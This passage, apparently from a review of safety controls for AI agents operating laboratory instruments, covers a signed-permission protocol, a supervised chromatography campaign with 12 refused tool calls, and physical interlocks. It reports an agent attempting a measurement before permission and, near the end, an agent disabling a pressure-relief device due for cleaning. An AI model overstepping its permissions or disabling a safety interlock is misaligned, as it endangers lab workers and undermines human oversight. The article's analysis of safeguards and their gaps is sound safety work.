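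A laboratory could also mislabel its own equipment, either through carelessness or to avoid interruptions. If it describes a hazardous operation as S1, the signature on the description is still valid, so checking the signature wouldn't reveal the mislabeling. Zhu and colleagues suggest minimum classes for each type of instrument, which an outside registry could check.

They expect that people who receive many requests will start approving them without reading, as the figures from Claude Code suggest they do. They propose keeping S3 operations rare and using standing permissions for common S2 ones. That seems sensible, but the token is useful because it is tied to one exact action, and a standing permission is not.

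Zhu and colleagues published this protocol as a specification and had not implemented it at the time. They planned to test it next with a simulated instrument on a laptop.

### An agent with a fixed allowance of measurements

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent limited control of a real instrument at the University of Toronto. The task was similar to the dye run. The agent had to find which of six oxidising systems, each at four strengths, made the most of a particular dye. The instrument used liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a sample into its components and identifies them by mass.

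Before the campaign, a researcher approved the objective, the method, the samples the agent could measure, the volume per injection and the number of injections. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent could choose and submit measurements without further approval. Software checked each request, first on the agent's server and then on the computer that controls the instrument.

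The agent worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. It flagged two samples as probable failed transfers and ranked the oxidants. Independent processing of the same data supported its choice of the best conditions, and comparison with an authentic sample of the dye confirmed that it had identified the right product.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. In one, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had given permission. The others involved problems such as a busy instrument, a full queue, or a sample that was already waiting. These cases show that the checks work in practice, but none stopped a chemical hazard. Liu and colleagues state that the checks do not assess whether an experiment is dangerous.

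People prepared all the reactions by hand, and the researcher asked for every sample to be measured, so the campaign did not test how well the agent chooses samples. To test this, Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data with different limits on the number of injections. The agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 28 injections available, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the samples in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st. The limit therefore changed how the agent searched, though only one replay used the limit of 28.

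About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the stored record, outside the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the higher limit had no effect, but anyone able to edit the record could have changed the limit without approval.

| System | Shown on real hardware | Simulated or replayed | Proposed or untested |
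|---|---|---|---|
| Duke filter | Approval of exact calls; calibration of trapped ions | The check of each program against device limits | Safe checking of programs that branch on measurements |
| Liquid chromatography agent | Measurements within approved limits; 12 refusals or deferrals | Choice of samples under a limited allowance | Emergency stop; assessment of chemical hazards; preparing reactions |
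| *Safe-SDL* and its follow-up | No results for the safety gate | Replay and simulation tests are planned | Monitoring and correction during a run |
| LAP | Nothing | A laptop simulation is planned | The whole protocol |

### Interlocks

An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous state, such as a switch that cuts off an X-ray beam when someone opens the door. It works the same way whether a command comes from a careful chemist, an agent making an error or an attacker.

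Other checks depend on the language model to different degrees. An agent that looks for hazards in its own plan depends on it completely. SciTrace also relies on a language model, whose mistakes can let a dangerous sequence through. The Duke filter applies fixed limits without a language model, but it relies on the operator's list of devices and the accuracy of the simulation, and it can't stop commands that bypass it.

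An emergency stop may not halt the instrument. The one in Liu and colleagues' system blocks new measurements but does not interrupt one already under way, and they did not test it during the campaign. LAP's emergency stop is a message, so it works only if the instrument's software acts on it. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues treat physical interlocks as the last line of defence and don't rely on what the software reports about them.

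Interlocks cover only the dangers that an engineer anticipated. A temperature cut-out set at 150 °C protects the heater but not a reaction that is safe only up to 75 °C. Laboratories change their reactions more often than equipment, so a chemist may have to adjust the cut-out for each new reaction.

An interlock also has to be one that the agent cannot disable. The pressure-relief device on the cleaning vessel offered the protection of an interlock, but the agent disabled it because the device was due for cleaning. The Duke laboratory's treatment of its oven suggests giving the agent no command that affects the relief device, so that only a person with a spanner could disable it. The chemist would then have to be there for every cleaning, and would probably notice the closed valve.
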